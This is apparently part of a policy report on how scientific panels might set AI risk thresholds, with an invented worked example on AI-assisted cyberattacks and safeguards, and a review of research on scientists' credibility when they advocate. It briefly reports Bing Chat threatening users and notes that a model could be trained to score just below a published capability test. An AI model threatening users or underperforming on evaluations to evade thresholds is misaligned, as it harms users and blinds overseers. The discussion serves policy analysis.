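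A panel can sometimes avoid the problem by calculating how much a precaution would have to reduce a risk to be worthwhile. Suppose a safety check delays a model, the delay causes five deaths a year through lost benefits, and the feared event would kill 10,000 people. Counting only expected deaths, the check is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of the event by more than 1 in 2,000. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 could both support a check that removes most of it. Somebody who thinks the chance is 1 in a million would still object, but the panel would at least have shown which disagreements affect the decision.

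### The least dramatic estimate

Scientists who wait for firm evidence can also mislead governments. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists lean towards cautious estimates because their profession values restraint and scepticism, and because they expect more criticism for a false alarm than for missing a danger. One piece of evidence was that sea level had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since the early 1990s, while the IPCC's central projection had been less than 2.

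The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s and stated that this range left out any future rapid changes in the flow of ice. Satellites had shown glaciers speeding up, notably after the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke apart in 2002, and some scientists worried about the much larger West Antarctic ice sheet. But existing models could not reproduce the acceleration, and the authors could not agree on how much it might add to sea-level rise.

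The summary disclosed the omission and gave no upper bound. But the top of the range in the 2001 report had been 88 cm, so anyone who compared only the headline figures would have thought the danger had shrunk. In 2013, when the IPCC included an estimate for ice flow, the top of its likely range for the end of the century was 82 cm.

In 2021 the IPCC handled this better by reporting, alongside its likely range, that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It labelled this as low confidence. A city planning a flood barrier can use that figure, but could easily overlook a footnote about ice missing from the projection. An AI panel could likewise report the worst outcome it cannot rule out alongside the one it expects.

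Brysse and her colleagues examined only a few cases, and the IPCC has also overstated risks. Its 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong, and correcting it in 2010 was a major embarrassment. This fits Brysse and her colleagues' explanation, since the dramatic error damaged the panel far more than the missing ice did. The incentives in AI are less one-sided because some companies benefit from making their models sound powerful. Still, the International AI Safety Report's findings on loss of control were out of date within months, so AI panels can be too cautious as well.

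### How much evidence to require

Setting a risk threshold too early also has drawbacks. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Delaying one model for nine months did little damage, but a law based on the same fear might have restricted every later model of that size. A panel that makes this mistake will also find it harder to get attention for its next warning. If the threshold is too high, however, a company can present anything below it as safe.

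Concerns like these motivate the call for "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted more research on marginal risk and a plan setting out which policies might suit which conditions. Bommasani and 19 others published a related article in *Science* in 2025.

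Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they find a model's openly offensive statements more readily than its subtler biases. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and note that five of the 17 authors they are replying to had undisclosed ties to companies.

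The authors should have disclosed those ties, but the ties do not make their argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco also has limits, since by the 1960s there was already a great deal of evidence that smoking kills. Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument when they distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing the first kind, such as a ban on releasing certain models. But they think it is a reason to adopt the second kind, such as a duty to register a model or report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures of the second kind. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

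The two groups agree more on this point than their language suggests. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though it didn't say what regulators should do about them, and none of these measures is a large commitment. The main dispute is about stopping a release. Anyone who demands strong evidence for blocking a release should also demand it for allowing one, because publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to reverse as a ban.

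As with alerts under the AI Act, a panel therefore needs much less evidence to name an ability that should lead to closer inspection than to recommend keeping a model off the market. It could name such an ability now, provided it specifies the test and setup, states its confidence, and sets a date for reviewing the threshold. Given the record of the past 18 months, that date should be months away rather than years.

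## A conditional map for AI risk thresholds

A panel can identify an ability that calls for closer inspection, but the government still has to decide whether a company may release a model that has it. A conditional pathway map, like the IPCC's for climate goals, would inform that decision by showing which safeguards different kinds of models need if the government accepts no more than a given level of risk. An AI panel could build such a map in six steps. The example below shows roughly what it would contain, using invented figures.

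### A worked example

The panel first chooses a harm and defines it precisely enough to count. Here the harm is a cyberattack that causes at least €1 billion in damage and is carried out with the help of a newly released AI model. The panel also has to set a time period, in this case one year. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

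The second step is to list several ceilings on the yearly chance of such an attack, say 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Practice in other industries gives little reason to pick one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers alone cannot settle acceptable failure rates for AI, and that no major jurisdiction has yet taken the regulatory action needed to set them. Yearly percentages also make the risk look smaller than it is, so the panel should print the ten-year figures beside them. A 5% yearly chance comes to about 40% over a decade, 1% to nearly 10%, and 0.1% to about 1%.

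Third, the panel links capability to harm. Suppose a level 1 model can complete the ten-stage attack on a power company with some human help, and a level 2 model can do it alone. Without safeguards, releasing the level 1 model creates a 10% chance of a serious attack each year, and releasing the level 2 model creates a 50% chance. Risk managers call this the inherent risk, and they call the risk that remains after safeguards the residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes this distinction from older safety practice.

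Safeguards come fourth. A basic package, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests and monitors its users, stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A strict package also restricts the model to vetted customers and stops 99%. Multiplying gives the residual risk:

| Model and safeguards | Yearly chance of an attack | Meets 5%? | Meets 1%? | Meets 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, none | 10% | No | No | No |
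| Level 1, basic | 2% | Yes | No | No |
| Level 1, strict | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Only just |
| Level 2, none | 50% | No | No | No |
| Level 2, basic | 10% | No | No | No |
| Level 2, strict | 0.5% | Yes | Yes | No |

The level 2 model fails the strictest ceiling on every branch. To meet it, safeguards would have to stop 99.8% of attacks.

The level 1 model with strict safeguards only just meets the ceiling under simple multiplication, which assumes that at most one attack could happen each year. If several independent attacks could happen, its yearly chance is about 0.105%, which exceeds the ceiling, and the figure for the level 2 model with basic safeguards rises from 10% to about 13%. A panel should not report a plain "yes" for a result this close to the ceiling.

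The fifth step adds costs and forgone benefits. Suppose the level 1 model is worth €2 billion a year to the public and the level 2 model, which would replace it, €6 billion. Basic safeguards cost €0.1 billion a year. Strict ones cost €0.3 billion and also lose a fifth of the benefits, because they shut out some legitimate users. The best option under the 5% ceiling is the level 2 model with strict safeguards, worth €4.5 billion a year after costs. It is also the best option under the 1% ceiling, so moving from 5% to 1% costs nothing. The 0.1% ceiling leaves only the level 1 model with strict safeguards, worth €1.3 billion a year after costs, so moving from 1% to 0.1% costs €3.2 billion a year. The panel can report all of this without judging whether the extra safety is worth the money.

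Real figures for benefits would be much harder to get. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit should offset one expected death by looking at aviation and using company revenues to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

### If the safeguards are worse than they look

The last step is to mark what nobody knows. In this example the most doubtful figure is probably the 99%, so the panel should show what happens if it is wrong. The table gives the most valuable option that still meets each ceiling:

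| Attacks that strict safeguards really stop | 5% ceiling | 1% ceiling | 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Level 2, strict (€4.5 billion) | Level 2, strict (€4.5 billion) | Level 1, strict (€1.3 billion) |
| 97% | Level 2, strict (€4.5 billion) | Level 1, strict (€1.3 billion) | Release neither |
| 85% | Level 1, basic (€1.9 billion) | Release neither | Release neither |

A drop from 99% to 97% triples the number of attacks that get through. A government that had chosen the 1% ceiling and released the level 2 model would be running a risk of 1.5% without knowing it.

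Telling whether safeguards block 97% or 99% of attacks takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks get through, testers would need about 300 independent attacks that all fail. To show the 99.8% required of the level 2 model under the strictest ceiling, they would need about 1,500. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of.

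The panel can rely less on such estimates if it inverts the table and lists the safeguard performance that each ceiling requires. Depending on the ceiling, safeguards must stop 50%, 90% or 99% of attacks at level 1, and 90%, 98% or 99.8% at level 2. The developer then has to show that its safeguards perform that well.

### The pieces that exist

Parts of such a map already exist, mostly outside the panels. The best known are the if-then commitments in companies' safety frameworks, which Holden Karnofsky explains in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In his main example, the tripwire is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person he imagines has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. A developer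 may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, must store it so that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it, and has to wait if it cannot do both.

This approach appeals because it lets people who disagree about when such a model will arrive agree on what to do when it does. Someone who expects it next year thinks the commitment will soon matter a great deal, while someone who never expects it thinks the commitment will require little more than some testing. Karnofsky also suggested that government AI safety institutes advise on where to set the tripwires. He accepts that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

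An if-then commitment amounts to a single branch of the map without a risk ceiling. It specifies which safeguards a capability calls for, but not how much risk remains with them in place. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make this their main criticism in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, arguing that if nobody measures the risk, nobody can tell whether the safeguards reduce it enough.

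Koessler and colleagues derive capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk. In 2024 they observed that companies taking a similar approach seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, for instance when the people who would misuse a model cannot get access to it. They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them while the estimates are unreliable, and a map with several ceilings fits that advice well.

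A government could use scenarios of AI progress to estimate how soon it might need each branch. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026), sets out four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The UK Government Office for Science has a similar set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it describes as tools for testing policies, not predictions. If level 2 arrives by 2027 in one scenario and not before 2030 in another, a government knows how long it may have to improve its safeguards. The scenarios describe how AI might develop, so somebody would still have to attach probabilities of harm and ceilings to them.

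### Putting numbers on cyber risk

Quantitative models of AI risk are the newest piece. Murray and colleagues built nine, each for one kind of cyberattack, such as phishing, ransomware against small firms or sabotage of infrastructure. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The output is an expected yearly loss for every level of test performance, which is close to the third step of the map.

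The estimates are shaky. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they covered just one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. For the rest, a language model simulated five experts. Where both groups judged the same scenario, the human experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. In two scenarios, the expected damage was lower with current AI, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the ones they had started from. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they have a good reason to publish them, which is to let experts see precisely where they disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, adds that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one containing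 a number.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a finished map. It compares ways of releasing the same model, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. In its central calculation, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To bring the extra harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public, or to 0.74% for a limit of $500 million. Keeping the model inside the company is the only option that clearly stays below the limit. Giving access to vetted customers might too, but only if independent audits show that the vetting, monitoring and other controls work well enough.

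This has the right form, with a ceiling, a capability level and the condition that connects them. The inputs are largely the researchers' own assumptions, as they say repeatedly. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the figures for how much each kind of release exposes the public have no outside source. They also take the $1 billion from California's SB 53, where it refers to a single incident, and compare it with a yearly total of mostly small frauds. The model leaves out AI's help to defenders, but about $18 billion remains even after excluding all phishing, email fraud and common malware, where defenders are probably strongest. The finding about public access therefore looks fairly robust on their assumptions, while the one about vetted customers depends on figures that nobody has measured.

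Anterola and colleagues do not reach a number for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and find that existing tests mostly measure the stages where information is the obstacle. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with stabilising or spreading an agent, the stages with the gravest potential consequences. For now, a panel's map of biological risk would mainly list missing evidence, which a government could still use to decide what research to fund.

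No scientific panel appears to have joined these pieces together. The International AI Safety Report compares companies' if-then commitments and draws on the OECD's scenarios, but it does not work out what different levels of acceptable risk would require. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the institutions that could provide independent risk assessments as "embryonic". Researchers also tend to work on the parts separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that some build scenarios while others estimate probabilities. The UN Panel is only allowed to synthesise existing research, so it could not build its own risk model, but it could invite outside teams to submit theirs, as the IPCC's working group did for its 1,200 scenarios.

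### No agreed model

The whole worked example depends on the 10% and the 50%, and there is no accepted way to calculate them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of 22 experts found no consensus about which type of model suits which AI risk. No one can check the models' results against past catastrophes of this kind, either.

Technical choices in a risk model can change its estimate a great deal. Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with an even chance of success. The attack succeeds 1 time in 16 if the steps are independent, but 1 time in 2 if a system that manages one step always manages the others.

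The workshop's answer was to use several models and compare them, which seems right. Suppose a second team puts the inherent risk at 2% for level 1 and 10% for level 2, a fifth of the first team's figures. Both teams agree that releasing the level 2 model without safeguards would exceed all three ceilings, and the panel can report that with some confidence. They disagree about whether strict safeguards bring level 2 within the 0.1% ceiling, since the first team gets 0.5% and the second exactly 0.1%, so the panel should mark that result as disputed. Jackson and colleagues add that models can be useful even when their totals differ widely, provided they rank the safeguards in the same order.

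A harder problem is that all the models might leave out the same dangers. A model covers only the scenarios someone thought to include, so many existing methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a release would exceed a risk ceiling, but not that it would stay within one, so today's models are better at ruling releases out than at clearing them. Developers seeking approval under a strict ceiling will find this unfair, and governments will have to decide who bears the burden of proof. The objection that models omit dangers remains unanswered, and it is strongest for biological weapons and loss of control, where there is the least evidence.

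### Who chooses the branches?

The example offers two models and two packages of safeguards, but it omits paying power companies to improve their defences, which might reduce the risk more cheaply than restricting the model. Leaving that option out steers the government towards restrictions. Edenhofer and Kowarsch proposed that climate maps include routes that political opponents favour, and the same remedy applies here. AI poses an additional difficulty because developers know most about which safeguards are possible and what they cost, so a panel that depends on them for its options may end up with the ones they prefer.

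The mapmaker also decides what each ceiling covers, which can matter more than the number. If five companies each release a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a serious attack, the combined chance is nearly 5%. If a government applies the 1% ceiling separately to ten kinds of disaster, it accepts a total of almost 10%. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, where regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed because the regulators had added up the separate limits. An AI panel should likewise add up the risks that its ceilings cover and publish the total.

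Publishing the options the panel rejected, with reasons, would also let critics see what is missing. This does not remove the objection, because someone still has to choose, but a biased choice is much less dangerous when everyone can see it.

### When an option on the map looks like advice

A government that sees "level 2, strict" on an official map may assume that strict safeguards exist and work, much as the IPCC's pathways lent credibility to carbon removal.

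A panel can mostly avoid this. It can label each safeguard as tested in use, tested in a laboratory or hypothetical, and print the failure branches as prominently as the others. Anterola and colleagues do something similar when they call their 1.5% an audit target, not evidence that any existing system of vetted access is good enough. Merely printing a ceiling of 5% may make it look like a respectable choice, and a minister under pressure from industry will be tempted to take the loosest figure on the page. Printing the limits for aviation and nuclear power beside it would show how unusual a 5% yearly chance of disaster is.

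### When developers read the map

AI developers can change their behaviour in response to a map, and some changes would make it wrong, whereas carbon dioxide warms the air by the same amount whatever the IPCC publishes. A developer could train a model to do well in ordinary use but score just below level 2 on the published test, or could produce conveniently low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to give developers an incentive to do this. They suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking each to estimate only one stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily adjust the total. Keeping some test problems secret would also help.

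Some reactions are beneficial. Under the 1% ceiling in the example, a developer whose strict safeguards stop only 97% of attacks could gain access to a market worth €4.5 billion by stopping 98%. Karnofsky similarly hopes that if-then commitments will make developers compete on safeguards. But he also describes an escape clause that lets a company drop its commitments if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. If companies used such clauses, the conditions on the map would stop holding when they matter most.

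Attackers and defenders react too, but most existing models describe only a snapshot of their behaviour. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks, a type of model that can include both attacks and defences but, in its standard form, cannot represent feedback between them. Jackson and colleagues consider it technically possible to add such dynamics, though this would require many more uncertain figures. The alternative is to keep the models simple and replace them often.

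The map's estimates would need replacing very often. Murray and colleagues tied theirs partly to Cybench, a hacking test. When they did their work in late 2025, a leading model solved 55% of its tasks. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test as too easy to be informative. A map published once a year, like the UN Panel's main report, would be out of date for much of that year. The panel could update the map in its shorter thematic briefs, but participants in the workshop doubted that the small field of AI risk modelling has the money and staff to keep up.

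## Does recommending a line cost scientists public trust?

A conditional map leaves governments to choose how much risk to accept. Many scientists would stop there even if their mandate let them go further, because they fear that recommending a policy would damage their credibility. *Advocacy*, a set of interviews with 47 climate scientists, reports fears that advocacy might discredit science with the public or make colleagues doubt that the advocate can still do objective work. Experiments on the public give only limited support to the first fear, because the loss of credibility depends heavily on what the scientist recommends.

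### One scientist, six Facebook posts

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment with 1,235 American adults, which they published in 2017. Everyone read a short biography of an invented Dr Dave Wilson, either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, and then one of six Facebook posts under his name. The posts, as described by Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, covered most of the scale of prescription:

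- a report that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million
- the same report with the risks of climate change added
- the pros and cons of two policies
- a call for action that did not specify which action
- support for limiting emissions from power plants
- support for building more nuclear power plants

Readers found Wilson about as credible when he backed emission limits as when he neutrally compared options. Only his post on nuclear power lowered his credibility, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* described the loss as slight. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, and Kotcher's team thought readers might have suspected Wilson of using climate change as a pretext for promoting nuclear power.

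The test was mild, since none of the posts was openly partisan and readers rated all of them as more scientific than political, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, a co-author's article in The Conversation. Wilson was also an older white man, which matches the stereotype of a scientist and may have given him more latitude. Conservatives found him less credible whether he advocated something or kept to the facts. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

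### Popular and unpopular measures

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested the nuclear result more systematically. They showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by Dr Wilson on one of four dangers. One version only gave information. Another also proposed a mild law, such as one requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants, and a third proposed a strict one, such as compulsory yearly flu shots. A separate group had rated how controversial each law was, from 1 to 5. The table compares Wilson's credibility, on a scale from 1 to 8, with the version that only gave information (n.s. means not statistically significant):

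| Topic | Mild law: controversy | Change in credibility | Strict law: controversy | Change in credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 1.8 | +0.22 (n.s.) | 4.1 | −0.38 |
| Climate change | 2.4 | +0.29 | 3.8 | +0.01 (n.s.) |
| Marijuana | 2.3 | −0.05 (n.s.) | 3.5 | +0.17 (n.s.) |
| Severe weather | 1.8 | +0.28 | 3.2 | +0.26 |

Among the strict laws, the more controversial the proposal, the worse its effect on Wilson's credibility. Four topics are too few to prove a rule, and two of the four changes could be due to chance. Still, three of the eight proposals raised his credibility and only one lowered it. Readers who thought he wanted to serve the public tended to trust him more, which helps explain the gains.

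An AI threshold is a specific measure, so these results are more relevant to it than results about general calls for action. If most people thought it sensible to keep a model off the market when it could help a novice attack a power grid, scientists who recommended doing so would probably lose little trust. Scientists who recommended a threshold that took away a popular chatbot might lose as much trust as Wilson did by recommending compulsory flu shots.

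### When a journal backed a candidate

Scientists lose the most public trust when they take sides in party politics. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in October 2020. In summer 2021, Zhang showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half an announcement about the journal's new design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

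The endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust that it was well informed rose by only 0.11. When Zhang then offered articles on vaccines and new COVID variants, 37% of the Trump supporters who had not seen the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article. Seeing the endorsement cut that share by 14 percentage points. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The endorsement hardly changed people's opinions of the candidates.

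Averaged over both camps in Zhang's sample, trust that the journal was well informed fell by about 0.27 standard deviations. The loss of trust in Wilson's flu shot experiment was almost the same size. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different kinds of trust, but it suggests that recommending an unpopular measure can reduce trust as much on average as an endorsement. The endorsement widened the gap between the parties because only one side lost trust.

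Individual scientists also lose credibility by taking sides. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with political tweets. Respondents rated strong Republicans 39% less credible than neutral academics, and strong Democrats 11% less. The losses were 9% for moderate Republicans and 7% for moderate Democrats. The researchers confirmed these results with another 2,000 Americans. In a further test, economists who only shared research on a politically charged subject lost credibility with readers whose views it contradicted. A panel can therefore lose some people's trust just by reporting evidence.

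Treating the acts separately makes these results easier to reconcile. Readers have little to disagree with in a general call for action, but they may dislike a specific measure. Endorsing a candidate associates the scientist with the candidate's other positions. A recommended AI threshold is initially a specific measure, but it could become partisan if one party adopted it and another campaigned against it.

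Trust also depends on what readers expect from scientists. Beall and colleagues cite an experiment by Anna Rabinovich and others in which a persuasive message raised trust when readers believed that climate scientists aim to persuade, and lowered it when they believed that scientists aim only to inform. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had fully expected one. A panel that promises to be non-prescriptive and then includes advice in its report, as the UN Panel did in its September brief, may therefore lose more trust than one whose job is to recommend.

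### What people say they want

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. 49% of respondents agreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, 23% disagreed and 28% did neither. The survey was online and probably overrepresented educated people in some countries.

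The University of Zurich's press release, *Global Trust in Science Remains Strong*, gives only the 23% figure, which could be misread as meaning that 77% are in favour. It also reports that a narrow majority, 52%, want scientists more involved in making policy.

People who want political decisions based on science do not always want scientists involved in politics. In the German surveys described in *An anchor in troubled times*, 56% of people wanted science-based political decisions in September 2019, when the question was about climate change, and 81% did in April 2020, when it was about COVID. But agreement that scientists should stay out of politics also rose.

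Advocacy can even make a scientist more credible when the subject is harmless. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch people a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. The professor who urged readers to remove their tiles came across as slightly more credible than the one who kept to the facts. But readers who worried little about climate change trusted the advocate a bit less, and the advocacy did not make people more inclined to change their gardens.

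The two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists can lose credibility by acknowledging their values, depending partly on whether the audience shares them. This complicates Douglas's case for disclosing judgments about borderline results. But it is a poor reason to hide those judgments, because critics who discovered them later would have much stronger grounds for complaint.

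### From one scientist to a panel

Most of these experiments concern one fictional scientist, and Eos noted that people might react differently to advocacy by an institution or a professional society. Zhang's study comes closest to testing advocacy by a group, but it examined a journal, *Nature*, endorsing a politician. Zhang also warns that endorsements from sources other than famous journals may not reduce trust in scientists in general.

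A panel might do worse than Dr Wilson, for two reasons. Most of his posts had no significant effect on trust in climate scientists as a group, but a panel claims to represent a whole field, so people who reject its advice may blame the field. The Dutch professor's gain came mainly from seeming sensitive and caring about society, perhaps because he had removed the tiles from his own garden, and a committee can't set a personal example in that way. On the other hand, opponents would find it harder to dismiss a threshold as one person's politics if 40 experts from different countries had agreed on it.

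Public trust may depend as much on the scientists' subject as on how many of them speak. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* warns against treating all scientific occupations alike. In 2025 Kathleen Hall Jamieson and colleagues found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they worried about unintended consequences, but that these views divided less along party lines. The researchers measured general opinion, not reactions to advice. If the public mainly doubts that AI scientists are careful enough, recommending a limit might improve their reputation, at least until the issue becomes partisan.

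Few members of the public will read a panel's report, so public trust also depends on headlines. After headlines like those about the UN Panel's brief, a panel may lose some of the trust it would have lost by recommending a policy, even if it didn't recommend one.

### What governments can take away

Governments' trust matters separately from the public's, because governments can withdraw a panel's money, members or approval. Public support does not fully protect a panel from this. In a 2025 survey of 28 countries cited by Nature's *The surprising truth about trust in science* (2026), 76% of people trusted scientists and only 49% trusted government leaders, but those leaders decide whether an official panel continues. Leaders can also affect public trust. Cologna and colleagues suggest that political leaders' attitudes may explain partisan distrust of scientists better than people's own ideology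 does.

The evidence on governments comes mainly from individual cases:

- In 2002 governments replaced Robert Watson as chair of the IPCC. The United States backed his rival, and ExxonMobil had earlier asked the White House whether he could be removed. Watson spoke bluntly about climate change, but the IPCC had recommended no policy.
- In 2009 the British government dismissed David Nutt as chair of its advisory council on drugs. The council's job was to recommend how strictly the law should treat each drug. Nutt's offence was to keep criticising the government in public after it had rejected the council's advice on cannabis.
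- Britain's Climate Change Committee has had a legal duty since 2008 to recommend limits on national emissions. Governments led by both main parties adopted the levels it advised for the first six five-year periods. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the law.

The United States also targeted bodies that do not recommend policy when it withdrew from the IPCC and voted against the UN Panel. These few prominent cases cannot show how often governments punish advisers, but they suggest that avoiding recommendations does little to protect a panel from a government that dislikes its subject. They also suggest that recommending a limit is safer when scientists have a legal mandate to do so, which the acid rain scientists had and the UN Panel lacks.

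For AI panels, the reaction of governments is probably a greater danger than a loss of public trust. A fall in trust of a quarter of a standard deviation would be unwelcome, but a panel could keep working. Its next assessment would be worse if it lost access to models or lost the members nominated by a country with frontier developers.

### The price of silence

Declining to recommend a threshold also has a drawback, because somebody else will set one. An article from Massey University argues that while scientists and the IPCC avoid advocacy, interest groups advocate instead, sometimes without evidence for their positions. In AI, the companies that sell the models set most of the thresholds.

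It is well established that people other than scientists set thresholds. It is harder to show that they do so because scientists don't recommend any, or that they would defer to scientists who did. The best evidence comes from air pollution and climate policy. European governments based their next sulphur treaty on the critical loads scientists had supplied, and the British climate committee's advice became law six times. But the European Commission has not acted on expert advice to raise its computing threshold.

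Scientists may also stay silent partly because they overestimate how much credibility they would lose by speaking. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to estimate the credibility penalty for political posts, and the scientists expected a larger one than the experiments had found. Many hesitated to share political views online, which may deprive the public of useful information. If independent scientists did propose a threshold, they would probably start with more public trust than companies. Beall and colleagues cite research by Christine Critchley in which people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones.

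The case for scientists staying out of politics is strongest when speaking out achieves nothing. Pielke points out in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden pleased people who already supported him and alienated those who did not. But American voters had plenty of other advice about the candidates. A minister has few independent sources on what a frontier model can do, so a panel's advice could be much more useful.

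*Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026) would allow political involvement only in the rare cases where the benefits to science exceed the loss of public trust. That test is too narrow for AI thresholds because it leaves out benefits to everyone else. If a recommended threshold prevented a serious cyberattack, it could be worth some loss of trust even if science gained nothing. A panel would also have to consider the chance that governments ignore its recommendation, and the harm if distrust led them to ignore its next warning.
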